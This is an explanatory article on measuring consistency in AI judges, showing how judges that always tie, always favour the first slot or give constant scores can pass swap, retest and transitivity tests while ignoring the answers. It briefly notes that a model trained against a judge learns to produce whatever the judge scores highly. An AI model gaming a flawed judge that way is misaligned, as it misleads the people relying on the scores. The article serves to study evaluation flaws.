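# Degenerate consistency in AI judges through ties, constant verdicts and middling scores

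## How AI judges are tested for consistency without correct answers

An AI judge is a large language model, together with its prompt and settings, that evaluates the outputs of other models. The usual name for this practice, LLM-as-a-judge, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Users strongly preferred the new chat assistants to the base models they were built on, but scores on standard benchmarks, which check short answers against a key, often didn't reflect the difference. Human readers could identify it, but they were slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tried GPT-4 and two other models as substitutes.

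The two main formats for AI judges are pairwise and pointwise. In pairwise judging, the judge sees a question and two answers, and names the better one or, if the prompt allows it, a tie. An answer's slot is its position, first or second. In pointwise judging, the judge sees a single answer and scores it on a fixed scale. Prompts differ a good deal within each format. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows ties only when the two responses are "truly indistinguishable", while *The Format is the Filter* (2026) offers five pairwise verdicts and three ways to rate a single answer: accept or reject, a five-point scale, or a hundred-point scale. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise judging needs only one score per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that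 it may miss fine differences, and that its scores probably shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge model changes.

AI judges were first used to compare models by setting their answers side by side and counting wins. They also choose among several answers from one model to the same question (best-of-N selection) and supply rewards in training, which adjusts a model to raise the judge's scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates the pairwise format with collecting preferences, and the pointwise format with reward modeling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students, where each answer needs its own score. A judge's faults matter more in training than on a leaderboard, because the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

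The obvious way to check an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts accepted as correct because human raters gave them or a program can verify them. But most requests to a chat assistant, unlike sums, have no verifiable answer, and human labels are expensive. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that judging 19,500 comparisons with a cheap model costs less than $7 and takes under an hour, while people would need about 100 days and $82,000.

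People also disagree with one another. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions written by Zheng and colleagues, two human experts gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties counted and 81% with ties left out (chance would give 33% and 50%). Carelessness explains only some of this disagreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe rating tasks as indeterminate when more than one rating is reasonable, as when the toxicity of a remark depends on the culture in which someone makes it. Collapsing several raters' votes into one gold label hides the disagreement and can mislead whoever relies on the label. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge that common validation methods ranked highest performed 34% worse than the one selected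 by their own method, which accounts for multiple reasonable ratings.

A judge's consistency can be tested without an answer key. If a judge prefers one answer to another, then reverses itself when the two answers change places, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, and the error can be counted without knowing which. Feng and colleagues built an evaluation suite called SAGE on this reasoning. They point out that a judge's contradictions give a lower bound on its error rate. They give no upper bound, since a judge that never contradicts itself may still be wrong every time. Across thirteen general-purpose models, SAGE's measures of inconsistency had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the models' errors on labelled questions. This is a good reason to use consistency as a proxy for accuracy, but a weaker one when a judge has been chosen or trained for its consistency, since none of the thirteen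 was.

### The swap, retest and transitivity tests

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. Answer X recommends six minutes, followed by cold water to stop the cooking. Answer Y is just "six minutes". Answer Z is three paragraphs long and recommends twelve minutes, which gives a hard yolk. A sensible judge ranks them X, Y, Z.

For the swap test, the evaluator shows the judge X first and Y second, then reverses them. A judge that prefers X must choose the first slot in one run and the second slot in the other. If it chooses the first slot both times, it has preferred X once and Y once. Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict about the answers in both orders. The three answers make three pairs, so one failure leaves a swap consistency of two thirds.

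Feng and colleagues define y(X,Y) as the judge's verdict when X is in the first slot, with 1 meaning it prefers X, −1 meaning it prefers Y, and 0 meaning a tie. The judge is consistent on the pair when y(X,Y) = −y(Y,X). A tie in both orders meets this condition, because zero is its own negative, but a tie in one order and a win in the other does not.

In a retest, the evaluator sends the identical prompt again, with the answers in the same slots. Retest consistency is the share of items on which the judge repeats its verdict. A pairwise judge fails on a pair if it picks X the first time and Y the second, and a pointwise judge fails on an answer if it scores it 4 and later 6. These changes come mostly from randomness in how language models pick words, which a setting called temperature controls. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word, rounding and the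 way the provider's machines group requests can change a verdict.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures inconsistency across more than two runs by the flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. Eight votes for X and two for Y give a flip rate of 20%. Over 50 runs on each of 29 tasks, two small OpenAI models had an average flip rate of 13.6%. That figure probably overstates pure randomness, because the study also shuffled the order of the answers between runs and used closely matched answers at a high temperature. *Jagged Judges* (2026) repeats each prompt ten times at temperature 0 and, in a variant, adds a random string to it. Frontier judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts in these tests.

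A judge's verdicts on several answers are transitive if they fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. No ranking fits a cycle, in which the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences among long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for cycles among triplets of models, one instruction at a time. Verdicts that include ties can also be intransitive, as when a judge ties X with Y and Y with Z but prefers X to Z.

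SAGE measures transitivity by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a valid ranking, counting both orders of every pair. This measure overlaps heavily with the swap test. No ranking can put X both above and below Y, so each pair that fails the swap test requires at least one change. SAGE's harder set has six answers per question, which makes fifteen pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25.0% of these pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes per question. For GPT-5-Chat, inconsistent pairs account for 6.54 of 6.70 changes. Order effects can therefore explain nearly all the intransitivity measured in these two judges, so reporting both scores adds little information.

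Of these checks, only the retest can reveal inconsistency in a pointwise judge. The judge scores one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap, and giving each answer a single number always produces a ranking without cycles.

### The swap test in MT-Bench

Later work commonly traces the swap test to Zheng and colleagues, who used it to measure position bias, a judge's tendency to favor the answer in one position. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

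| Judge | Consistent under swapping | Favored first slot | Favored second slot | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1's inconsistency came partly from the assistants' names rather than their positions, and renaming the assistants in the prompt raised its consistency to 56.2%. The test was also deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the paired answers apart. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared answers from GPT-3.5 with answers from the much weaker LLaMA-13B. A swap score therefore depends on the pairs as much as on the judge, and scores from different sets of pairs are not comparable.

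Current judges do far better, though results vary. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested sixteen judges and found that the median judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 0.9% for GPT-6 on JudgeBench.

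To handle this bias, Zheng and colleagues took a conservative approach. They ran every comparison in both orders and declared a win only when the same answer won twice. If the verdict flipped, they counted it as a tie. They also mention an alternative, which is to assign slots at random and let the errors average out over many comparisons. Requiring two wins is a sensible safeguard against false wins, but it means that a judge that always names the first slot produces only ties. Its final tally is the same as that of a judge that found every pair equal.

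This side effect appears in their results. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and Claude 84% when ties were excluded, but GPT-4's figure rests on 1,944 of 3,066 votes and Claude's on only 1,475 of 3,062. Ties also affect win rates. In *The Format is the Filter*, every comparison that a judge leaves unresolved scores 0.5. A judge that resolves fewer comparisons therefore pulls all the models' win rates toward one half, so win rates from different judges are not comparable.

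Zheng and colleagues also tried to raise consistency by adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's swap consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they did not adopt the change, partly because the longer prompt cost more. They cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy", and in their follow-up GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as well with the examples as without them. In GPT-3.5, the examples mainly moved the bias from the first slot to the second. One of the three examples showed a tie, so some of GPT-4's gain may consist of extra ties, but the published figures do not separate pairs on which a judge declared a tie twice from pairs on which it picked the same winner twice.

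### Degenerate consistency

That missing breakdown matters because a judge can get a high consistency score with verdicts that depend little or not at all on the answers. This is degenerate consistency, and it takes three forms. A judge may declare ties, finding X, Y and Z equal in every comparison. It may return a constant verdict, such as "the first answer is better", whatever the first answer is. Or it may give middling scores, such as 7 out of 10 for all three answers, including the one with the hard yolk. Such judges can score perfectly on one or more of the tests while ignoring the answers.

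A tie or a score of 7 is uninformative if the judge would have given it even to different answers. Otherwise it can be a sound verdict, since two identical answers should tie and many answers deserve a 7. The degree to which verdicts depend on the answers can vary, even for one judge. A judge may compare the answers carefully when one is plainly worse, but default to a tie or to the position it favors when they are close.

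A judge that always prefers the longer answer has a different fault. It is decisive and stable, and its verdicts depend on the answers, but on their length rather than their quality. Given the three answers about the egg, it ranks Z first, X second and Y last on every repeat, regardless of the order in which they are presented. It therefore gets full marks on all three tests, even though the answer it ranks first gives a hard yolk.

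Zheng and colleagues found that some judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. They took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Length is now a weaker example, because Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges, though they tested only one pairwise prompt. Judges may favor other surface features instead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that rules based only on the surface form of the answers reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public data sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that followed such a rule would get about a third of those votes wrong but could still be perfectly consistent.

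Empty verdicts and a bias toward longer answers need different checks. Empty verdicts tend to show up in the judge's own output as many ties, one answer position that wins far too often, or the same score repeated. A judge that favors longer answers produces verdicts that look just like a good judge's, so detecting the bias requires someone who knows which answers are correct.

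## What judges that ignore the answers score on each test

Three hypothetical judges show how well a judge can score without reading the answers. The first declares every pair a tie, the second always picks the answer in the first slot, and the third, a pointwise judge, gives every answer 3 out of 5. Their verdicts never depend on the answers, so their results can be calculated without running an experiment.

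All three get perfect retest scores. Retest consistency falls when randomness in the model's output changes a verdict, and these judges always give the same verdict. Real judges also do well on retests. For SAGE, Feng and colleagues had a judge compare 800 pairs 20 times each and concluded that a single verdict matches the judge's usual verdict on that pair at least 97% of the time. Yet the thirteen models they tested were inconsistent when the answers were swapped on between 25% and 57% of SAGE's harder pairs. A judge can therefore do well on retests while being badly biased or ignoring the answers.

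### Results on the swap test

The always-tie judge passes the swap test on every pair, because a tie stays a tie when the answers change places. The always-first judge picks a different answer after every swap, so its swap consistency is 0%.

That result holds only if the evaluator compares verdicts about the answers. Judges usually report a letter, A for the first slot and B for the second, and after the swap each letter stands for the other answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, therefore translates the letters before comparing them: A becomes B, B becomes A, and a tie stays a tie. An evaluator who only checks whether the letter stayed the same gives the always-first judge 100%. A judge that picks the better answer in every pair gets 0%, because its letter changes after each swap. The always-tie judge gets 100% with either method.

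The swap test does not apply to the judge that gives every answer 3 out of 5. However, evaluators can convert scores into pairwise verdicts by preferring the higher-scoring answer. Order does not affect this comparison, so every pointwise judge gets 100%. The judge that only gives 3s becomes the always-tie judge.

### How presentation decides transitivity

If X, Y and Z all tie, they fit a ranking in which they share one place, so the always-tie judge never violates transitivity. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, likewise classes three mutual ties as consistent. The judge that gives only 3s gets the same result, as does any pointwise judge that scores each answer once. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that converting scores into pairs may still introduce intransitivity. This could happen if the judge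 rescores an answer for each comparison, or if the evaluator treats small differences as ties. With a margin of half a point, for example, 4.0 ties with 3.7 and 3.7 ties with 3.4, but 4.0 beats 3.4, and no ranking fits all three results. Neither problem affects the judge that gives only 3s, because its scores never differ.

The always-first judge's result depends only on how the evaluator presents the pairs. If the evaluator keeps the answers in a list and always puts the earlier one in the first slot, the judge's ranking matches the list and has no violations. With the list X, Y, Z, the judge prefers X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z. With the list Z, Y, X, it produces the opposite ranking, again with no violations.

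This could do harm where rankings decide who gets help. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had language models compare homeless households competing for housing services and emergency patients waiting for treatment. They point out that a method can shuffle the candidates and answer every comparison from the shuffled list. Its answers are then perfectly transitive within each run, but its rankings vary widely between runs. They therefore recommend measuring agreement between runs as well as transitivity. Measuring agreement would expose the always-first judge only if the evaluator reshuffled the list between runs. If the households stay in alphabetical order, the judge ranks them alphabetically every time and scores perfectly on both measures. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics cannot detect a judge that is "biased in a perfectly consistent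 way".

If the evaluator assigns the slots at random, each of the always-first judge's verdicts is a coin flip between two answers. Three answers make three pairs, so there are eight equally likely sets of verdicts. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles (X over Y over Z over X, and the reverse), so the judge produces cycles in 25% of triples.

The always-first judge scores worse on transitivity as the number of answers grows, even though its behavior doesn't change. Pokharel and colleagues measure transitivity with the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith devised for human judges. It equals 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible. Three answers form only one triple, which can be cyclic. With more answers, only some of the triples can be cyclic at once, at most 8 of 20 for six answers and 1,120 of 4,060 for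 thirty. The always-first judge therefore has an expected coefficient of 0.75 on three answers, 0.38 on six and 0.09 on thirty.

An evaluator may merge the verdicts from both orders, as MT-Bench does. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties, and all its violations disappear. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders has the same effect. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found a similar effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its preferences clustered at the two extremes when the answers were shown in random order, but formed a sharp peak at 0.5, the value of a tie, when averaged over both orders.

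| Judge | Retest consistency | Swap consistency | Intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge, for comparison | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always a tie | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always the first slot | 100% | 0% (100% if the evaluator compares letters) | 0% with a fixed list; 25% with random slots; 0% with both orders merged |
| Always 3 out of 5 | 100% | Not applicable (100% after conversion to pairs) | 0% |

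The top two rows are identical, so even an evaluator who runs all three tests cannot tell the always-tie judge from an accurate one.

### Judges that tie on some pairs

Real judges are rarely this extreme, but ties can raise a score long before they become universal. Suppose a judge ties on a share t of pairs, in both orders, and has a swap consistency of c on the rest, where it always names a winner. All the ties pass the swap test, and so does a share c of the other pairs. The judge's overall swap consistency is therefore

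t + (1 − t)c.

With c = 0.70 and no ties, the score is 0.70. If the judge ties on half the pairs, the score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85, and if it ties on 80% of them, the score rises to 0.94. On 100 pairs, the judge without ties finds a stable winner 70 times and reverses itself 30 times. The judge with 80 ties finds a stable winner 14 times and reverses itself 6 times. The second judge is no more reliable when it chooses a winner, and it supplies a fifth as many usable preferences, yet it scores 24 points higher.

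Ties help inconsistent judges most. If a judge ties on a fraction t of pairs and is consistent on a fraction c of the rest, ties raise its score above c by t(1 − c). A judge that is only 40% consistent when it names a winner can tie on half the pairs and score 0.70, the same as a judge that never ties and is 70% consistent.

These gains depend on the judge tying on the same pairs in both orders. Suppose it ties at random, with probability t in each order independently. It then ties twice on a share t² of pairs and names a winner both times on a share (1 − t)². The remaining pairs combine a tie with a win, and they all fail. The score becomes t² + (1 − t)²c, which is 0.425 for c = 0.70 and t = 0.5. With the same c, random ties lower the score below 0.70, its value without ties, unless the judge ties in more than 82% of its comparisons.

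### Why scattered ties break transitivity and universal ties restore it

Ties have a similar effect on transitivity. The true ranking of the three answers about the egg is X, Y, Z. Suppose a judge declares a tie on each pair independently with probability t and otherwise picks the better answer. Its verdicts are the same in both orders, so it passes every swap test. Whether its three verdicts fit a ranking depends on how many are ties.

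| Ties among the three pairs | Probability | Violates transitivity? |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − t)³ | No |
| One | 3t(1 − t)² | Only if the tie is between X and Z |
| Two | 3t²(1 − t) | Yes |
| Three | t³ | No |

A single tie between X and Y does no harm, since both can share first place above Z. A single tie between Y and Z is harmless too. But if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X cannot tie with Z. One tie in three therefore causes a violation, with a total probability of t(1 − t)². Two ties always cause one, because they put all three answers level while the third verdict names a winner. Adding the two cases gives

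t(1 − t)² + 3t²(1 − t) = t + t² − 2t³.

The violation rate rises from 0.11 at t = 0.1 to 0.50 at t = 0.5. It peaks at about 0.53 when the judge ties on 61% of pairs, then falls to 0.14 at t = 0.95 and to zero at t = 1. A developer could therefore lower the violation rate of a judge that ties on half its pairs by making it tie on nearly all of them.

None of these violations is a cycle, because the judge is right whenever it names a winner. A measure that counts only cycles, such as the one in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), gives this judge a perfect score at every value of t. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts two ties and a win as a violation. Three possible verdicts on each of three pairs give 27 combinations, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* lists the 14 that fit no ranking. Two of the 14 are cycles, and the other twelve contain one or two ties. A published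 violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the paper defines a violation.

The rate of transitivity violations also depends on how ties are defined. In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo violated transitivity in 21% to 23% of cases when averaged preferences between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as ties, but in 2% or less when any departure from 0.5 counted as a win. Similarly, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties drive 85% to 90% of transitivity violations.

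The formula's weakest assumption is that every pair is equally likely to tie. A sensible judge ties more often when two answers are close. If it never ties X with Z, but ties X with Y and Y with Z with probability t each, the violation rate is only t², or 0.01 at t = 0.1. But a judge that can always tell X from Z, and can never tell X from Y or Y from Z, violates transitivity every time. It does worse on this test than a judge that ties everything, even though each of its verdicts accurately reflects what it can distinguish.

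### What SAGE gives a judge that always ties

SAGE uses two measures that need no gold labels, and lower scores are better on both. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is 1 minus swap consistency. Weak total order violation (TOV) measures transitivity by counting the changes needed to reach a valid ranking. Each of SAGE's 650 questions has six answers and takes 30 verdicts, two for each pair.

SAGE heavily penalizes the always-first judge but does not penalize the always-tie judge. The always-tie judge has an IPI of 0, because its verdicts never change, and a TOV of 0, because six tied answers are already a valid ranking. The always-first judge has an IPI of 1, the worst possible, because it contradicts itself on all 15 pairs, and a TOV of 15, because one verdict in each pair has to change.

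The always-tie judge would also be following its instructions, because SAGE's main prompt offers a tie as one of three verdicts. Feng and colleagues tried two other prompts on one model to check whether wording mattered, but those offer a tie as well. They don't report tie rates (the share of comparisons on which a judge declares a tie), and neither measure penalizes ties. The following table adds the two imaginary judges to some of their results.

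| Judge | IPI, easy set | TOV, easy set | IPI, hard set | TOV, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a tie (imaginary) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 1.33 | 0.269 | 4.35 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.16 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 2.24 | 0.332 | 6.52 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 4.43 | 0.464 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 3.41 | 0.573 | 8.87 |
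| Always the first slot (imaginary) | 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

The imaginary judge that always ties comes first on both sets. Always tying is plainly wrong on the easy set, where the six answers come from six models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to the very small Llama 3.2 1B. On the hard set, many ties may be deserved because all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Pair Difficulty Matters* adds that even a well-calibrated judge is often inconsistent on close pairs, so a high IPI on the hard set is weaker evidence against a judge than the same figure on the easy set.

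Twenty graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions, and Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people. The human IPI therefore includes disagreement between annotators, whereas a model's IPI measures only its inconsistency with itself. Comparing the two does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more self-consistent than a person.

### Checks on SAGE's results

Feng and colleagues validated SAGE in several ways, but only some of the checks could have exposed a judge that scored well by giving ties. One of these compared SAGE scores with errors on labelled questions from RewardBench2, an existing test of judges. The prompt they print for RewardBench2 shows four answers and tells the judge to pick one. If they used this prompt to measure errors, a judge that owed its low IPI to ties could no longer have given them, and it would have made more errors than its IPI suggested.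 The two rankings matched closely, which is some evidence that ties did not seriously distort the order of the thirteen models. The scores also had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with errors on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where one answer is right and the other only looks appealing.

Feng and colleagues also compared SAGE scores with the width of each judge's confidence intervals on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated leaderboard, treating narrower intervals as a sign of a more reliable judge. The correlations were 0.64 for IPI and 0.60 for TOV. But the leaderboard also permits ties, and it estimates each interval by repeatedly resampling the verdicts. If every verdict is a tie, every resample gives the same result and the interval has zero width, so the always-tie judge would look perfectly reliable on this check too.

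SAGE includes one comparison that the judge with constant 3s should fail. Feng and colleagues had each model score every answer twice, averaged the scores, and checked whether the model also preferred the higher-scoring answer in a direct comparison. The two formats agreed on 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard pairs for GPT-5-Chat, and on 69% and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that gives only 3s never scores one answer above another, so it gets 0% by this definition. Feng and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a poorly calibrated sense of quality in direct scoring. Equal scores could also explain part of the drop on the hard set, where the answers are alike, but the published rates do not separate equal scores from contradictory ones.

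### What improved real judges' scores

Several changes made judges more consistent in SAGE. When a model first wrote a set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, IPI fell by 16% and TOV by 11%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise shift their criteria from pair to pair, and call this situational preference. Panels of three models mostly beat their best member, by up to 15%. Debate among several copies of one model usually made things worse, raising the IPI of a small Qwen model on the hard set from 0.386 to 0.651. In some debates, a confident but false opening claim persuaded the other participants.

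Training on preference data helped five of six specialized judges on the hard set. M-Prometheus-7B had an IPI of 0.528, against 0.815 for the model it was built from. If a judge had no preference for either slot, its two verdicts on a pair would be independent draws from the same three possibilities. They would match at least a third of the time, so the judge's expected IPI could not exceed 0.67. The base model's 0.815 therefore means that slots influenced its verdicts. The sixth judge, JudgeLRM-3B, got worse after training. Feng and colleagues blame its training data, in which a correct one-word answer scored 2 while a jumble of unrelated questions scored 4.

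Each of these gains is ambiguous without tie rates. A lower IPI may mean that a judge names the same winner more often, or that it now ties on pairs where it used to reverse itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have reached its swap consistency of 0.75 on the hard set by never tying and being consistent on three quarters of pairs. It could equally have done so by tying on half the pairs and being consistent on half of the rest, the rate expected from coin flips.

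Judging by its TOV, Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did not scatter many stable ties at random. If a judge tied 10% of its pairs at random and ranked the others correctly in both orders, its verdicts would need about two changes per question, because most such ties conflict with the ranking and repairing each one takes one change in each order. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts need only 0.33 changes beyond those that its inconsistent pairs already require. It could still have tied all six answers on some questions, or grouped similar answers into levels, since neither adds to TOV.

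*Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants in materials and battery science, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare systems on 50 problems in both orders. It describes Pro as "highly tie-prone" and Flash as more decisive. Pro agreed with the benchmark's own ranking 40% of the time and Flash 60%, even though Pro rarely made strong contradictory judgments. The task and prompt were different, so this isn't evidence that Pro tied often in SAGE. But Pro and Flash hold the top two places on SAGE's hard set, only 0.019 apart in IPI, and a modest difference in their tie rates would be enough to explain that gap.

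## Judges that favor one slot or one label

The swap test exposes a judge that always picks the first slot, but many evaluations show each pair in only one order. In those evaluations, a constant verdict can look accurate as well as consistent. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes how this happened in its own benchmark.

### A benchmark that rewarded answering A

JudgeSense measures whether a judge keeps its verdict when someone rewords its instructions, for example from "Which response is better?" to "Choose the preferred response". A judge's score is the share of items on which it returns the same label under both wordings, so a perfect score is 1.000. Two of the four tasks are pairwise, and in these the judge picks either the passage more relevant to a query or the better of two responses. In the other two, the judge either decides whether a statement is true or rates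 a text's coherence on a five-point scale.

In the first version, the correct candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered A got the same score as a perfect judge. Twelve of the thirteen judges answered A on every pair and scored 1.000 on both pairwise tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues then reversed about half the pairs and reported that eleven judges still answered only A, which they took as confirmation of position bias.

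They withdrew this version after review. The fixed order was one of its three faults. The second was that the program's code contained 75 ready-made items, which the paper had described as coming from existing benchmarks. The third was that one wording of the truth task asked whether a response contained errors, so NO meant "accurate", but the scoring compared raw labels. A judge that answered both wordings correctly said YES to one and NO to the other and was marked as contradicting itself, while a judge that said YES to both was marked as consistent. Comparing letters after a swap is the same mistake. Every judge had nearly the same flip rate on these items, which suggested that the fault lay in the benchmark.

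The rebuilt version has 880 items from datasets with human labels and shows every pair in both orders. A judge that always answers A now gets 50% of the pairs right. Its rewording score would still be 1.000, because the answers keep their slots when the wording changes. Balancing the orders therefore exposes a constant judge only if the evaluator also checks accuracy or counts labels.

None of the 25 judges in the new version always answers A. The median judge answers A on 52% of relevance comparisons and 50% of preference comparisons, and no judge exceeds 60% on either task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate, 4.5% on the preference task, but 43% of its outputs on that task were unreadable and its run stopped after 44 of 260 comparisons. All 25 judges get at least 70% of the relevance comparisons right.

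Seven of the thirteen original models are also in the new version, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. A fixed habit of answering A would have appeared again in these models, so the old result more likely came from the faulty benchmark than from the judges. JudgeSense is therefore weak evidence that real judges return constant verdicts, but it clearly shows that a benchmark can fail to detect a constant verdict.

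RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs with a known preferred answer in each, has the same problem. Norman and colleagues found that the standard program for loading it puts every preferred answer in the first slot, so a judge that always picks the first slot would match every label. Chance-corrected agreement, which discounts the matches expected from guessing, errs in the opposite direction and gives every judge zero. If all the correct labels are A, a judge that answers A 90% of the time matches 90% of them whether or not it reads the answers, so the correction discounts all of its matches. When they randomized the slots, chance-corrected agreement rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

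### Judges that say YES to everything

A judge can also give constant verdicts when there are no slots to choose between. A reviewer of JudgeSense pointed out that a judge that answers YES to every question gives consistent verdicts under any rewording. Retests do not expose this problem either. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording by subtracting a judge's retest consistency from its rewording score. The judge that always says YES scores 1.000 − 1.000 = 0, the same as a careful judge with perfectly stable verdicts.

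The judge doesn't have to be this extreme to benefit. Suppose it ignores the statements and says YES at random with probability p. Two of its verdicts on the same statement match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 0.5, the judge agrees with itself half the time. At p = 0.95, it agrees with itself 90.5% of the time, but its accuracy is 50% in both cases because half of the statements in the truth task are accurate.

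Bellibatlu and colleagues looked for such judges by calculating the entropy of each judge's labels, which measures how evenly a judge spreads its verdicts. If a judge uses label k for a share pₖ of the items, the entropy in bits is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. This is 0 for a judge that gives everything the same label and 1 for a judge that splits its verdicts evenly between two labels. The judge that says YES 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29. The lowest value for any real judge on any task was 0.881, about the same as a 70/30 split between two labels, so none came close to always giving the same verdict.

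A judge that flips a coin gets a full bit of entropy, so high entropy doesn't show that a judge has read the answers. Low entropy isn't always a fault either, since an accurate judge would say YES to 95% of the statements if 95% of them were true. The check works here because the correct labels are balanced, so the evaluator can compare the judge's labels with that balance.

### Stable verdicts with a strong slot preference

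Norman and colleagues evaluated 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts, all at temperature 0. For most judges, they repeated every comparison three to five times in each order. They measured position bias as how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. Before testing the newest models, they predicted that at least one judge would have both a retest score above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10.

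Two judges met both conditions on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest retest score in the study, 0.992, and also the highest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a retest score of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. These retest scores are corrected for chance, but the correction does not remove the effect of position bias, because a judge that repeats the same biased choice on every run agrees with itself more than chance would predict.

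The sizes of these biases are uncertain. If a judge always names a winner, each pair on which it picks the same answer in both orders gives one win to each slot. Only flips can move the first slot's share of wins away from one half, and each percentage point of flips moves it by at most half a point. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, so its bias by this definition should not exceed 0.095, but the published figure is twice that. Ties may explain the difference, because MT-Bench allows them and counting them as losses for the first slot would lower its share of wins. Or the published figure may be the difference between the flips toward each slot, without the halving. The flip rates are easier to interpret, and they support the main finding that Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict on a retest but changed it on nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs after a swap.

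Both judges' verdicts carried some information about the answers. Qwen 3 8B agreed with human verdicts on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were left out, compared with 85% for the best judge in the study. Qwen did much worse on JudgeBench, where it flipped its verdict on 37% of pairs and matched the correct label 64.5% of the time. Its slot preference did the most harm on pairs where it had trouble telling the answers apart.

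### Which slot a judge favors

Neither swap consistency nor the position bias reported by Norman and colleagues shows which slot benefits from a judge's flips. A judge that awards 60% of wins to the first slot has a bias of 0.10, and so does one that awards it 40%. The direction matters to anyone who always shows one system's answers first, because it determines whether the bias helps or hurts that system.

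*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a large study of position bias, measures which slot a judge favors with a score called preference fairness. The score compares how often a judge picks the first slot in both orders with how often it picks the second slot in both. It is negative when the first slot is favored, positive when the second is favored, and zero when the two balance. A judge that picks at random should also score about zero, so preference fairness supplements swap consistency rather than replacing it.

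*Pair Difficulty Matters* uses a simpler version, the share of inconsistent pairs on which the judge chose the first slot both times. In the study, six small models judged which of two school reading passages from CLEAR was easier to understand, and compared pairs of student essays from ASAP 2.0. The table below combines the published consistency rates with the direction of the flips. The last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's final ranking and human ratings.

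| Judge | Texts | Same text in both orders | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | CLEAR | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ASAP | 73% | 1% | 26% | 0.674 |
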